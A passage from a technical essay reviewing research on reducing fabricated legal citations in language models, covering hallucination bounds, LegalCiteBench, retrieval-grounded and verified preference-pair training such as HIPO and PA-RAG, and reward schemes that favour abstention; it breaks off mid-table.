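Here $|E_c|$ is the number of plausible wrong answers to question $c$, and $\delta$ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. A model with a small $\delta$ is well calibrated.

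Alan Turing's estimate uses the singleton rate to predict how many future questions will be about something new. If a fifth of the examples so far appeared only once, about a fifth of future questions will be about something new. The model can only guess at those, and when there are thousands of wrong answers for each right one, almost every guess is wrong. A real model may also fail to retain a fact it saw once, which would add errors.

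Suppose the training text contains 100 million places where a case name appears with its reporter citation. Much-cited decisions account for 80 million of them, and the other 20 million are cases that appear only once, so the singleton rate is 0.2. If every case has at least 10,000 plausible wrong citations, the second term is at most 0.0002. The third is $(35+6\times 18.4)/10{,}000$, or about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated base model would then give a false citation at least 18.5% of the time, if case names come up as often as they do in the training text. A lawyer who asks mostly about obscure trial court decisions would see a higher rate, because famous cases lower the average. With 1 million examples and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%.

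Kalai and colleagues stress that these errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a fixed database and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in their sense. Ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero, while later training can raise it again. The bound therefore allows preference training to stop a model from inventing citations, but not to supply the right citation when neither the training text nor the preference pairs contain it.

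The theorem also fits legal research imperfectly. It assumes that each question has a single arbitrary answer, which is true when a user asks for the citation of a named case. But many cases could answer a request for one in which a court extended a deadline, and a model only needs to remember one famous decision to give a good answer. Missing knowledge is probably not the only cause of fabrication either. If it were, training should add fewer false citations on questions about widely cited sources than on questions about obscure ones, but in Naboulsi's experiment it added about as many on both. Still, a model with 8 billion parameters may remember poorly even a case that every lawyer knows.

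### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts that a model lacks, and it can do damage, as Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first tested what one Google model, PaLM 2-S, already knew by asking it each trivia question in ten different prompts and collecting 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was true of 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it closed-book on other questions.

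The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all and had become worse at everything else. When the model was trained on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on the facts it had originally known best was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of giving answers for which it has no basis.

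Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, repeated the test with invented people, which let them control exactly what a model had seen. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. Most experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with checks on models of up to 32 billion parameters. When every training example about one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it already knew.

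The share of new facts in the whole training set mattered less than whether an attribute had any familiar examples left. Accuracy declined slowly at first when the researchers kept the familiar examples, but when they removed those examples, even a small number of new facts did serious harm. Adding some familiar facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

A set of preference pairs built from rarely cited decisions could resemble the worst of these conditions, because nearly every chosen citation would be new to the model. Whether DPO does the same harm is an open question, which Gekhman and colleagues left to future work. Dang and colleagues studied imitation of correct answers instead. DPO might do less harm, since it can lower its loss by making the rejected citation less probable without making the chosen one more so, but then the model would not learn the real citation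 either. The cautious choice is to build most of the pairs from cases the model can already sometimes recall, though this limits how much the training can help with obscure authority.

### LegalCiteBench

The theorem and the trivia experiments suggest that models should be bad at recalling case citations. LegalCiteBench, which Chen and colleagues released in May 2026, shows how bad. Its 1,000 opinions come from the past decade of the Case Law Access Project, a digital collection at Harvard Law School's library. Language models summarized the opinions and wrote most of the questions, but the answer key comes from the opinions and their records. The best score of 6.80, for recalling the authorities behind an opinion, belongs to one of five tasks:

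| Task | Items | What the model has to do | Scores of the 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation retrieval | 4,899 | Name the cases that a court cited, given a lawyer's question | 0.06 to 6.80 |
| Citation completion | 4,899 | Name the remaining cases, given two to four of them | 0.83 to 6.35 |
| Error detection | 5,474 | Find and correct a wrong volume, page or reporter | 41.08 to 75.59 |
| Case matching | 1,997 | Name the case behind an anonymized set of facts | 34.62 to 74.00 |
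| Case verification | 6,377 | Decide whether a cited case is the right one, and correct it if not | 67.04 to 96.07 |

The scores for retrieval and completion are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's citations that are in the answer key) with recall (the share of the answer key that the model found). In the other tasks, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded each answer from 0 to 5, and Chen and colleagues converted the grades to a 100-point scale.

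Those grades are generous. In case matching, naming a wrong case earns 2 points out of 5, so a model that is wrong every time can score 40. Seventeen of the 21 models scored between 36 and 44. One with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 53, well above Claude Sonnet 4.5, which makes the grading look doubtful. The near-zero scores on retrieval and completion are easier to trust because they depend on matching exact citation strings.

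Bigger models recalled only slightly more. Llama 3.1 scored 3.82 on retrieval with 70 billion parameters and 1.47 with 8 billion. SaulLM-54B, which had extra training on legal text, was the best at detecting errors but scored only 3.77 on retrieval. The test does not include the largest current models, which may do better.

The models rarely declined to answer when they could not answer correctly. Chen and colleagues define a misleading answer rate across retrieval, completion and case matching as the share of answers scoring 40 or less that name at least one specific case. The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for GPT-5-mini.

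This rate counts real cases outside the answer key as misleading too, so it is not a fabrication rate. Reviewers sorted a sample of the unmatched citations into nonexistent, malformed, irrelevant and potentially relevant, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many fell into each group. The instructions told the models to act as legal research experts and list the relevant cases directly, so some of the rate comes from the models following instructions.

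The researchers instructed three open models not to guess if they were uncertain of the exact citation. The misleading answer rate fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98.3% for Mistral 7B. The instruction made two of the models decline more often, but correct answers stayed near zero in all three, as one would expect if the models lacked the knowledge.

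Case verification produced the highest scores, which supports retrieval because the prompt contains the information needed to answer. In the example that Chen and colleagues print, the first sentence of the prompt names the right case and the last asks whether the lawyer can cite a different one, so a model can answer by comparing the two names. Mistral 7B scored 96.07 on this task and 2.85 on citation retrieval.

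### Preference pairs with documents in the prompt

Citations are much easier to check during training when the prompt contains the documents. In closed-book training, checking that a cited decision exists requires a database of every decision the model might cite. With documents supplied, the program only has to check whether the cited item is one of them. Checking whether the item supports the model's statement is still harder, but the text needed for the comparison is already in the prompt.

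GopherCite, which DeepMind built in 2022, was an early example. It answered questions with verbatim quotations from web pages, and human raters judged whether the quotation supported the answer. DeepMind trained the system on these preferences, so someone still had to read the evidence for each comparison.

*PA-RAG* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) automated this step for questions answered from Wikipedia. Its model receives a question and several numbered documents, and cites the documents by number. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters, which predicts whether one text supports another, checks every citation in an answer.

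When a citation fails, a program tries combinations of the supplied documents (31 for five documents) until one supports the statement. When a citation passes, the program removes any document that isn't needed to support the statement. The corrected citation becomes the chosen half of a preference pair, and the original the rejected half.

The prompt for each pair includes the model's own answer up to where the bad citation begins. The two halves of the pair therefore differ only in the citation, so tone and length cannot obscure that difference. The researchers made 22,525 pairs.

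The citation pairs helped, but most of the improvement came earlier. Before any of this training, the documents Llama 2 7B cited on one set of questions fully supported its statements in 20.5% of cases (citation recall), and 34.5% of its citations were relevant (citation precision). SFT on 58,858 corrected answers raised these figures to 75.7% and 70.2%. Two rounds of DPO aimed at complete answers changed them little. The citation pairs then raised recall from 75.3% to 77.7% and precision from 71.6% to 76.8%. With Llama 3 8B on another set, the citation pairs raised precision by 3.7 points and lowered recall by 1.7.

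The same entailment model made the training labels and graded the final answers, so some of the gain may come from fitting that model's quirks, although earlier human evaluations found that its judgments correlate with people's. The experiment also provides almost no evidence about fabrication, because a model that cites "document 3" cannot easily invent a source. Nearly all its citation errors are misgrounded citations.

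### The Thai experiment

The closest legal experiment concerns statutes. In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about Thai law, sampling ten answers per question. A search program supplied ten sections of law with each question, and the model had to give its reasoning, an answer and a list of the sections it relied on.

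The citation reward has three parts:

- up to 1 point for the required format
- up to 0.5 points if the cited sections were among those supplied, available only to answers that pass the format check
- up to 1 point for the F1 score against the correct sections, available only to answers that pass both checks

Suppose the correct sections are A and B, and the search found both. A correctly formatted answer that cites A and B scores 2.5. If it cites A and an irrelevant supplied section instead, it scores 2.0, because its precision and recall are both one half. If it cites A and a section from outside the prompt, it scores only 1.0 if the second check is all or nothing, because failing that check also loses the F1 points. The reward thus penalizes citing a section outside the supplied text more than citing the wrong section within it.

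The researchers added a reward for the answer itself. One version measured its similarity to a reference answer with a small program. The other used a 72-billion-parameter judge, which cost about two and a half times as much to train with. They tested the models on corporate and commercial law, the subject of the training data, and on tax rulings, which the models had not trained on and which often need several sections at once. The table gives the citation F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

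| Model | Test | Before | SFT | GRPO, similarity reward | GRPO, judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Commercial | 0.410 | 0.569 | 0.715 | 0.680 |
| | Tax | 0.211 | 0.098 | 0.156 | 0.168 |
| Typhoon2 | Commercial | 0.360 | 0.574 | 0.683 | 0.651 |
| | Tax | 0.127 | 0.107 | 0.211 | 0.204 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5 | Commercial | 0.430 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.720 |
| | Tax | 0.185 | 0.104 | 0.248 | 0.209 |

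On commercial law, GRPO beat SFT in every comparison, and the best of the small models matched GPT-4o's 0.714. On tax law, SFT made all three models worse. GRPO improved the two that had extra training on Thai text but not Qwen2.5. The smallest of these gains, from 0.185 to 0.209, is within the variation between runs.

Better citations sometimes came with worse answers. With the similarity reward, OpenThaiGPT1.5 cited tax law more accurately, but its answers covered less of the content in the reference answers (a score of 0.250, down from 0.337). The researchers also trained this model with the citation reward alone. Its citation F1 on commercial law reached 0.670, lower than with either answer reward, and its answers were slightly worse than before training. On tax law, its citations were also slightly worse than before training. A citation reward seems to work better when the model is also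 rewarded for good answers.

These are the most encouraging results so far for a citation reward in law. They show that GRPO can improve the selection of authority from a short list, in this case numbered sections of statutes that a search program had already found. F1 does not distinguish an invented section from a real but wrong one, so the results do not show how much GRPO reduces fabrication.

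### When search fails

One objection is that search can return the wrong documents. Akarajaradwong and colleagues calculated the best F1 that any model could reach with the sections their search supplied. It was 0.922 on commercial law but only 0.481 on tax law. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.457 on the tax questions and GPT-4o scored 0.438, so both had almost no room to improve without better search. The small models stayed far below the maximum even after GRPO, and they often failed to cite the right section when it was in the prompt.

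Case law may be even harder to search. Chen and colleagues point out that opinions are long, public collections are large, and the same decision can appear under different citations. The opinion that shares the most words with a lawyer's question may also have been decided on a different legal ground.

A model can also misread the right case. Even the commercial tools that Magesh and colleagues tested, which search real legal collections, gave some wrong or misgrounded answers. Checking that a cited case is in the prompt doesn't catch these errors. PA-RAG's entailment check is a better example for legal training to follow, but PA-RAG applied it to short factual statements from Wikipedia. Deciding whether a forty-page opinion supports a proposition is a different task, because the sentence that seems to match may be the losing side's argument.

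Training on supplied text is least able to correct for authority that the search missed. Suppose the only correct section is B and the search did not find it. Under the Thai reward, an answer that cites B from memory earns 1.0, while one that cites an irrelevant supplied section earns 1.5. The rule is defensible because a citation from memory is usually false, but it teaches the model to cite something from the list even when nothing on the list is right. The reward also doesn't account for a later decision that vacated the supplied one, since an opinion's text doesn't show what a higher court did to it afterward.

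Kalai and colleagues also argue that a test marking answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing whenever a model's search finds nothing useful. Removing that reward requires different scoring.

Training data could also prepare a model for a failed search, but PA-RAG's did not. Wu and colleagues added irrelevant documents to some prompts, but always alongside documents that contained the full answer. At one stage they removed useful documents, which led the model to write incomplete answers, but they then used those as the rejected answers to a prompt with all the documents restored. The model was therefore never trained on a question that its documents could not answer, which is when a lawyer most needs it not to make up an answer.

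## The view that verified preference pairs can teach accurate citation

Some researchers want to train the model itself to cite accurately, because supplying documents doesn't help when the search misses the right authority. They propose preference pairs in which a checker has verified the citation in the chosen answer and the rejected answer contains a false one. The labels then don't depend on raters who judge a citation by how it looks, and the model needs no documents when it answers.

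Verified preference pairs can teach accurate citation only if developers can produce thousands of correct labels cheaply and a model trained on them also cites accurately on questions outside the training set. Researchers have made good progress on the labels. There is less evidence on new questions, and it comes from statutes, which a model can memorize far more easily than case law because there are far fewer of them.

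### Ways to build a pair

A lawyer who looks up the citation and reads the source can give the most reliable label, because the lawyer checks both that the source exists and that it supports the claim. But this takes a lot of time. For *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) needed more than 200 hours of lawyers' time to build a test of 1,988 questions about Chinese statutes, or about six minutes per question. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would take about 1,000 hours, and court opinions take longer to read than statutes.

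A cheaper method is to have the model answer questions and check its answers with an automatic checker. Answers that fail become the rejected halves of preference pairs. The main advantage of these pairs is that they target mistakes the model really makes. But the checker's errors become errors in the labels, and a model that rarely cites correctly can't supply the chosen halves. Those must come from elsewhere, so they may contain citations the model has never learned.

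Researchers can also start with a text that cites real sources and corrupt a citation by rule, for example by changing its number. This takes almost no effort, and the chosen citation is certain to be real. But the corrupted one may be a mistake that the model is very unlikely to make. In that case, DPO makes the mistake even less likely, which hardly changes what the model writes.

Finally, a stronger language model can choose between two answers. It can judge whether a source is relevant, which a database lookup can't do, but Hou and colleagues' results suggest that it may miss false citations that look right.

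### Easy, medium and hard rejected answers

The choice of rejected answer determines what a pair can teach. Take again the prompt about damages for loss of society under the Warsaw Convention, with *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co.*, 516 U.S. 217 (1996), as the chosen answer. Three possible rejected answers are:

| Difficulty | Rejected answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co., 9516 U.S. 217 (1996) | The volume does not exist |
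| Medium | Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co., 516 U.S. 271 (1996) | Two digits of the page number have changed places |
| Hard | Eastern Airlines, Inc. v. Floyd, 499 U.S. 530 (1991) | The decision is real and concerns the same treaty, but it is about purely mental injuries |

If a fabricated citation has a volume number that is too high, a model can reject it from that number alone, because the Supreme Court's reports have only hundreds of volumes. A preference pair with such a citation teaches the range of volume numbers, which a model trained on a lot of legal text has probably learned already.

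The model can reject the medium answer only if it has learned this particular citation. If *Zicherman* appeared many times in its training data, the pair could make its recall of the citation more reliable. Otherwise the pair teaches at most one page number, which doesn't help the model cite other cases. Many such pairs could even do the kind of harm that Gekhman and colleagues found in fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts.

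The hard answer passes an existence check, so the labeler must know what both decisions held. This pair could teach the model which kind of authority fits which question. That lesson is more likely to carry over to new questions because legal relevance, unlike page numbers, follows patterns. But training on the pair also makes a real citation less probable, and a training set built only from such pairs would contain no invented cases as the worse answer. A sensible set would mix hard pairs with medium ones about cases the model already partly knows.

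### HIPO on Chinese statutes

Hu and colleagues ran the most complete test of this view in law. They applied their method, hard sample-aware iterative direct preference optimization (HIPO), to two open chat models, GLM4 with 9 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 7 billion. The models answered without access to outside sources. Of the 1,988 test questions, 1,384 were civil, mostly from a law firm's consultations, and 604 came from criminal judgments.

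The researchers first needed training answers with correct citations. They had GPT-4-turbo answer questions from a public Chinese dataset and extracted the statutes it cited. For each citation, a program found the provision with the most similar text in a database of real statutes, and GPT-4-turbo revised its answer to match. This produced 12,149 examples. To cover provisions the questions missed, they also gave GPT-4-turbo individual provisions and had it write questions and answers about them, which added 3,883 examples.

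The correction step sometimes fails. On 100 hard questions, lawyers accepted 74% to 84% of the replacements, depending on which model had written the answer. A failed replacement turns a fabricated citation into a misgrounded one, in which the statute is real but does not support the point. Such failures were less common in the training data, where lawyers rejected fewer than 4% of 100 sampled examples.

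Both models then went through SFT on these answers, followed by three rounds of preference training. Each round had these steps:

1. The current model answers the training questions. Its answers become the rejected halves of the pairs, and the corrected GPT-4-turbo answers are the chosen halves.
2. A program removes a question if the model's statutes pass the check and its answer is similar enough to the chosen one.
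3. The model trains on the remaining pairs. The loss is the DPO loss plus a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. The reference model is the one from the previous round.

The main measure is the non-hallucinated statute rate, the share of statutes in the models' answers that pass the check:

| Training | GLM4 9B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| SFT | 26.9% | 24.2% |
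| SFT, then DPO | 28.7% | 24.7% |
| SFT, then SimPO | 31.4% | 28.5% |
| SFT, then HIPO | 38.4% | 27.4% |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement, about 20 of GLM4's 32 points and 17 of Qwen2's 20. Ordinary DPO added less than 2 points to either model. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, did better than HIPO on Qwen2, so HIPO has a clear lead on only one model. Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how much these figures vary by chance.

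Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time for GLM4. With the plain DPO loss in place of the combined one, the rate was 32.9%. Without the filter that drops questions the model has already solved, it was only 28.5%, about the same as with ordinary DPO. They explain that the filter leaves the model with increasingly hard examples. It probably also removes bad labels. The model's own answer is always the rejected one, so when the model has solved a question, training on the pair lowers the probability of a correct citation. The filter doesn't remove all such pairs, because an answer with correct statutes stays in if its wording differs enough from the chosen answer.

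The paper's pseudocode contradicts its text on this step. According to the text, the program removes examples without hallucinations, but the pseudocode adds an example to the training set only if its answer has no hallucinations. Followed literally, the pseudocode would train the model against its own correct answers. This is probably a slip, since the drop to 28.5% makes sense only if the filter works as the text describes. The text is therefore the better guide for reproducing the method.

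The value of repeating the rounds is harder to judge. The comparison has a row for HIPO "without iteration", but its figures are identical to those for SFT, so it seems to show the model with no preference training. Both models improved with each round. GLM4 reached 32.4% after one round, 33.9% after two and 38.4% after three, and Qwen2 reached 24.4%, 25.8% and 27.4%. Hu and colleagues write that the gains level off after the third round, but they report no results beyond it.

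### What the statute rate measures

The test behind the 38.4% rate is much stricter than checking whether a statute exists, so the other 61.6% of the statutes are not necessarily fabricated. According to the main text, each statute is compared with the "golden reference statute", which suggests that a real statute counts as hallucinated if the reference answer doesn't include it. The appendix instead describes a program that finds the closest match in a database of real statutes and compares the name, number and wording, so a real statute can pass even if it isn't in the reference answer.

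Read literally, the rule passes a citation only if the model reproduces the full wording of the real provision, so a citation with the right name and number but paraphrased content fails. But when a language model extracts the statutes, it is instructed to skip any citation without content, so an invented article mentioned only by number would not count against the model that wrote the answer.

These rules may explain some surprisingly low scores, such as 5.0% for Llama 3.1 405B and 16.0% for GPT-4o. Models that haven't learned to recite Chinese statutes word for word will often fail, even when they cite the right article. SFT teaches recitation directly, so some of its large effect may be a change from paraphrasing to quoting. But the measure's results matched the majority view of three lawyers on 98 of 100 sampled answers. Either paraphrases were rare in that sample, or the lawyers also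 treated a misquoted statute as hallucinated.

Another difficulty is that HIPO chooses its training questions with the same measure used to grade the results, so a higher score may partly reflect a better fit to the measure. Two other ratings, which were not used to select the data, show a smaller advantage. Language models rated the relevance of the cited statutes from 0 to 10, and GLM4 scored 5.8 after SFT, 6.9 after DPO, 7.0 after SimPO and 7.0 after HIPO. For the truthfulness of its legal advice, it scored between 9.0 and 9.1 after all three kinds of preference training. Preference training thus seems to have helped GLM4 choose more relevant statutes, but HIPO was hardly better at this than the simpler methods. For Qwen2, though, HIPO led on both ratings.

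The trained GLM4 also improved from 54.4% to 63.0% on a separate benchmark's multiple-choice questions about legal cases. This suggests it learned more than how to quote, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of HIPO from that of SFT.

Hu and colleagues also report that their method beats retrieval, which would be important evidence against the view that citations should come from supplied documents. They gave untrained models the three provisions a search program ranked highest, and found little improvement. But this comparison measures only how closely an answer resembles the reference answer, and GPT-4-turbo drafted both the training answers and the reference answers to the civil questions. The trained models therefore had an advantage in style. The comparison does not show which method produces fewer false statutes.

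The results are still good evidence that training can improve closed-book citation of statutes. The test covers 835 provisions in a few areas of law, and the common ones appear often in legal text, so a model can learn the list. American case law has many more decisions that are rarely cited, and the theorem by Kalai and colleagues suggests that a model will do worst on those.

### Corrupted citations in Ukrainian law

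Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, tried the way of building pairs that takes the least work. The paper mainly examines whether a graph of citations from Ukrainian court decisions can be used to check citations, but it also describes Citation Grounding DPO, a training method that takes its pairs from the graph. The graph currently links more than 58 million decisions to about 27,600 articles of the country's legal codes, which suggests how much more there is to memorize in case law than in statutes.

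Ovcharov selected 2,244 decisions from 2024 that each cited at least three different provisions, and made one pair from each. A fixed template supplied the text of both answers, which differ only in one corrupted citation. The program corrupts citations in three ways:

- It replaces the article with another article of the same code, in about a quarter of the pairs.
- It replaces the code with an unrelated one, in about half.
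- It replaces the article number with a nonexistent one between 9000 and 9999, in about a quarter.

The program has labels for four types. The fourth, "anachronism", was supposed to cite a law that did not yet exist when the case was decided, but the program ignores dates and picks an article from another legal code.

Ovcharov trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,795 of the pairs, in three runs. On 224 other pairs, the trained model favored the real citation over the corrupted one 99.7% of the time on average. Its accuracy passed 95% within 30 training steps, after it had seen just over a quarter of the training pairs.

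Such fast learning suggests that the task was easy, and Ovcharov explains why. No Ukrainian code has an article numbered 9000 or higher, and the Civil Code ends at 1308. A model can therefore reject these citations by the length of the number, without knowing what any article says. When the program changes the code, the new code often doesn't fit the surrounding text, as when a citation to the Criminal Code appears in boilerplate about a civil dispute. The remaining pairs, which substitute another article of the same code, look harder. But courts cite some articles constantly and most of them rarely, so a model could do well on these pairs by preferring the more familiar number. Ovcharov did not test this.

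The result is also no evidence of how well the model cites in free generation, because it never had to write a citation. The accuracy test only compares the probabilities of two supplied texts, whereas a model answering a lawyer's question has to pick one article out of thousands. The mistakes it is likely to make there also differ from the corrupted citations. Ovcharov found two invented articles in commercial models' answers, and their numbers, 393 and 1522, look far more ordinary than 9417.

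Even the large average reward margin, 25.9, is hard to interpret. If it includes the factor $\beta=0.1$, as is usual, the log-ratios of the two texts differed by about 259. Ovcharov reports only the margin, not the value for each text, so the real citation may have become more or less probable than before training.

The first version of the paper made much larger claims, reporting 98.5% accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model and calling the graph an effective substitute for human oversight. Ovcharov now writes that no run with those settings exists, and he has withdrawn the claim about oversight. Any account that gives the 98.5% figure relies on the first version. For a real test, he recommends evaluating text that the model writes itself and using harder corruptions, such as neighboring articles from the same chapter or provisions that were no longer in force on the date of the decision.

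### Why the real citation can become less probable

Medium and hard pairs bring a problem of their own, because the DPO loss can fall even as the real citation becomes less probable.

Suppose a model that must cite *Zicherman* gives the correct citation 10% of the time, the one with page 271 another 10%, and other false versions 80%. After training on the medium pair, these rates become 5%, 0.1% and 94.9%. The log-ratio is −0.69 for the chosen citation and −4.61 for the rejected one, so with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. Yet the model now gives a false citation 95% of the time, up from 90%, because both citations in the pair lost probability to other false versions.

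One cause lies in the tokens that follow the difference. Both answers in the medium pair end with "(1996)". Suppose the model gives "1996" a probability of 0.9 after the correct page number and 0.6 after the wrong one. The two contexts are almost the same, so a change in the weights that raises the score of "1996" in one context will raise it about equally in the other. (The score, or logit, is the number that the model converts into a probability.) If the score rises by a small amount $\epsilon$, the log-probability rises by $(1-p)\epsilon$, where $p$ is the current probability:

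$$\text{chosen: } (1-0.9)\,\epsilon=0.1\,\epsilon,\qquad \text{rejected: } (1-0.6)\,\epsilon=0.4\,\epsilon$$

The rejected answer gains more, so the gap between the answers shrinks by $0.3\epsilon$. DPO widens the gap by lowering the score, which makes the correct year less probable in both answers. Training favors the correct token at the page number, but in a long answer, hundreds of tokens that are the same in both answers may follow the citation, and their small effects add up.

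Pal and colleagues found in their 2024 paper on the Smaug models that chosen answers lose probability especially when the two answers in a pair differ by only a few tokens. Corrupting one citation in a long text produces this kind of pair.

A common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer. HIPO's version is

$$L_{\text{HIPO}}=h(y_l)\,\frac{-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}+L_{\text{DPO}}$$

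where $h(y_l)$ is a weight that depends on the hallucinated statutes in the rejected answer, and $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen one. The new term looks only at the chosen answer and rises whenever that answer becomes less probable. If the *Zicherman* citation were the whole answer and counted as one token with a weight of 1, the term would rise from 2.30 to 3.00. This is far more than the 0.18 by which the DPO loss fell, so training would no longer favor the change.

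The protection is weaker in long answers because HIPO divides the term by the answer's length. In a 400-token answer, the same drop in the probability of one citation would raise the term by less than 0.002. The term therefore protects better against a general drop in the chosen answer's probability than against the loss of one citation. A version for case law could apply the term only to the citation's tokens.

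In Hu and colleagues' experiment, GLM4's rate was 5.5 points higher with the combined loss than with plain DPO. That fits this explanation, but they did not report the probabilities of the chosen answers. The extra term also trains the model further to imitate correct statutes, which could have produced the same gain.

### Pair designs from other legal tasks

Pairs with small differences can work when the prompt includes the source. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, trained models to extract requirements from long regulations in the prompt. The two answers in each pair differ in one detail, such as a pressure limit that is 10% to 20% too high or too low, "should" in place of "shall", or a missing condition. The share of wrong details in a 7-billion-parameter model's answers was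 0.28 before training, 0.19 after SFT, 0.15 after DPO with ordinary pairs and 0.11 after DPO with the one-detail pairs.

Unlike Ovcharov's result, these figures come from answers that the model wrote. But the model could copy the right number from the prompt, so the training may have taught it to use the prompt more accurately without teaching it new facts. Liu, Chong and colleagues attribute the gain to the training signal being concentrated on the changed tokens, where the average gradient was 3.8 times as large as at the others. Their proof guarantees this concentration only if the identical tokens after the change contribute little in total. With one changed token and a ratio of 3.8, the guarantee covers at most three later tokens, so the measured improvement is better evidence for the method than the proof is.

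The same models also had to cite the passages that supported their conclusions. Their citation F1 score was 0.73 with the full method, 0.66 without an extra likelihood term for correct quotations, and 0.64 without the one-detail pairs. Both the term and the pairs seem to help models cite supplied text accurately.

Another design gives more weight to pairs whose rejected answers are worse. Yoo, Wu and Cao (2026), in *Pointer-Augmented Autoregressive Generation of Patent Claims with Joint Topology and Content Decoding*, trained a model to draft patent claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent protects. Fixed rules scored the model's own drafts from 0 to 4.5, and the worse drafts became the rejected answers in 5,417 pairs. A pair has a weight of 0.8 if its rejected draft scored 0.9, and 0.2 if the draft scored 3.6.

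With this weighting, 84.2% of the model's outputs were complete sets of claims that a program could parse, compared with 31.6% after standard DPO. But the weights also make the training steps smaller. When Yoo and colleagues weighted all pairs equally and shrank the steps to match, the share was 71.4%. Based on a single run, smaller steps therefore explain about 40 points of the difference and the unequal weights about 13. A similar scheme for citations could give an invented case more weight than a wrong year.

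Better scores on an automatic measure don't guarantee better legal text. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025) built pairs from summaries of Icelandic Supreme Court rulings and used them for DPO and for reinforcement learning with a reward model. They conclude that preference training improved the summaries' legal accuracy but not the quality of the Icelandic. For their smaller model, DPO raised the word overlap with human summaries from 0.283 to 0.338, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.269. But a lawyer who ranked five models' summaries of 25 rulings put these versions in the opposite order. The reinforcement learning version came first with an average rank of 2.20, just ahead of the SFT version at 2.36, and the DPO version came last at 3.68.

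The one study of this kind on American case law aimed to improve legal reasoning rather than citation accuracy. In *Knowledge Graph-Assisted LLM Post-Training for Enhanced Legal Reasoning*, Song, Bonifazi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to extract facts, issues, rules and conclusions from about 12,000 cases and link them in a graph. The prompt for each pair describes some facts and a legal issue. The chosen answer lists the rules that the graph connects to them, and the rejected answer lists other rules from the graph. Because the graph misses some connections, the same Claude model removed any rejected rules that might apply. These are hard pairs in the sense of the *Zicherman* example, since the rejected rules are mostly real law that doesn't fit the issue.

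After SFT, Song and colleagues used DPO to train three models with 30 to 70 billion parameters on about 5,300 such pairs, adding a small likelihood term for the chosen answers. On a test of choosing the right holding from a list, Llama 3.1 70B scored 71.6 before training, 73.4 after SFT and 75.1 after DPO. DPO improved on SFT in at least 11 of 14 tasks for each model. The gains suggest that training on pairs can teach a model, to some extent, which rule fits a legal issue. Song and colleagues did not measure fabricated citations, and the chosen rule in the example they print is a plain sentence with no case name, volume or page.

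## The view that the model should be rewarded for withholding a citation

When the chosen answer in every preference pair contains a citation, the model never learns that it may leave one out. Some researchers would therefore reward abstention, meaning an answer that gives no citation and says the model is unsure of one. Abstention is easier to learn than millions of volume and page numbers, because the model only has to recognize when its memory is likely to fail.

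The reward for withholding a citation is hard to set, because a model that never cites anything avoids false cases but is useless to a lawyer. Abstaining has to score better than a poor guess but worse than a good citation.

### Why guessing wins under ordinary scoring

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being correct can expect $p$ points from giving it and none from abstaining, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a model that is only 1% sure of a case. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting ignorance, but it may still rank such an answer below a fair one that contains a false statement.

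On the main benchmarks, a model that admits ignorance ranks below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a few extra tests for hallucination won't help much unless those benchmarks change their scoring. The argument applies equally to training, because a GRPO reward of 1 for a real case and 0 for anything else gives the model no reason to abstain.

### A penalty that sets a threshold

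The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. A correct citation earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong citation earns $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The expected score from citing is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. So $t$ is the confidence above which citing pays.

Suppose a model is 40% sure that the case it remembers is the right one. At $t=0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$, and the expected score is $0.4\times1-0.6\times3=-1.4$. Abstaining earns 0, so the model should withhold the citation. A lower threshold would reverse this:

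| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | Expected score at 40% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
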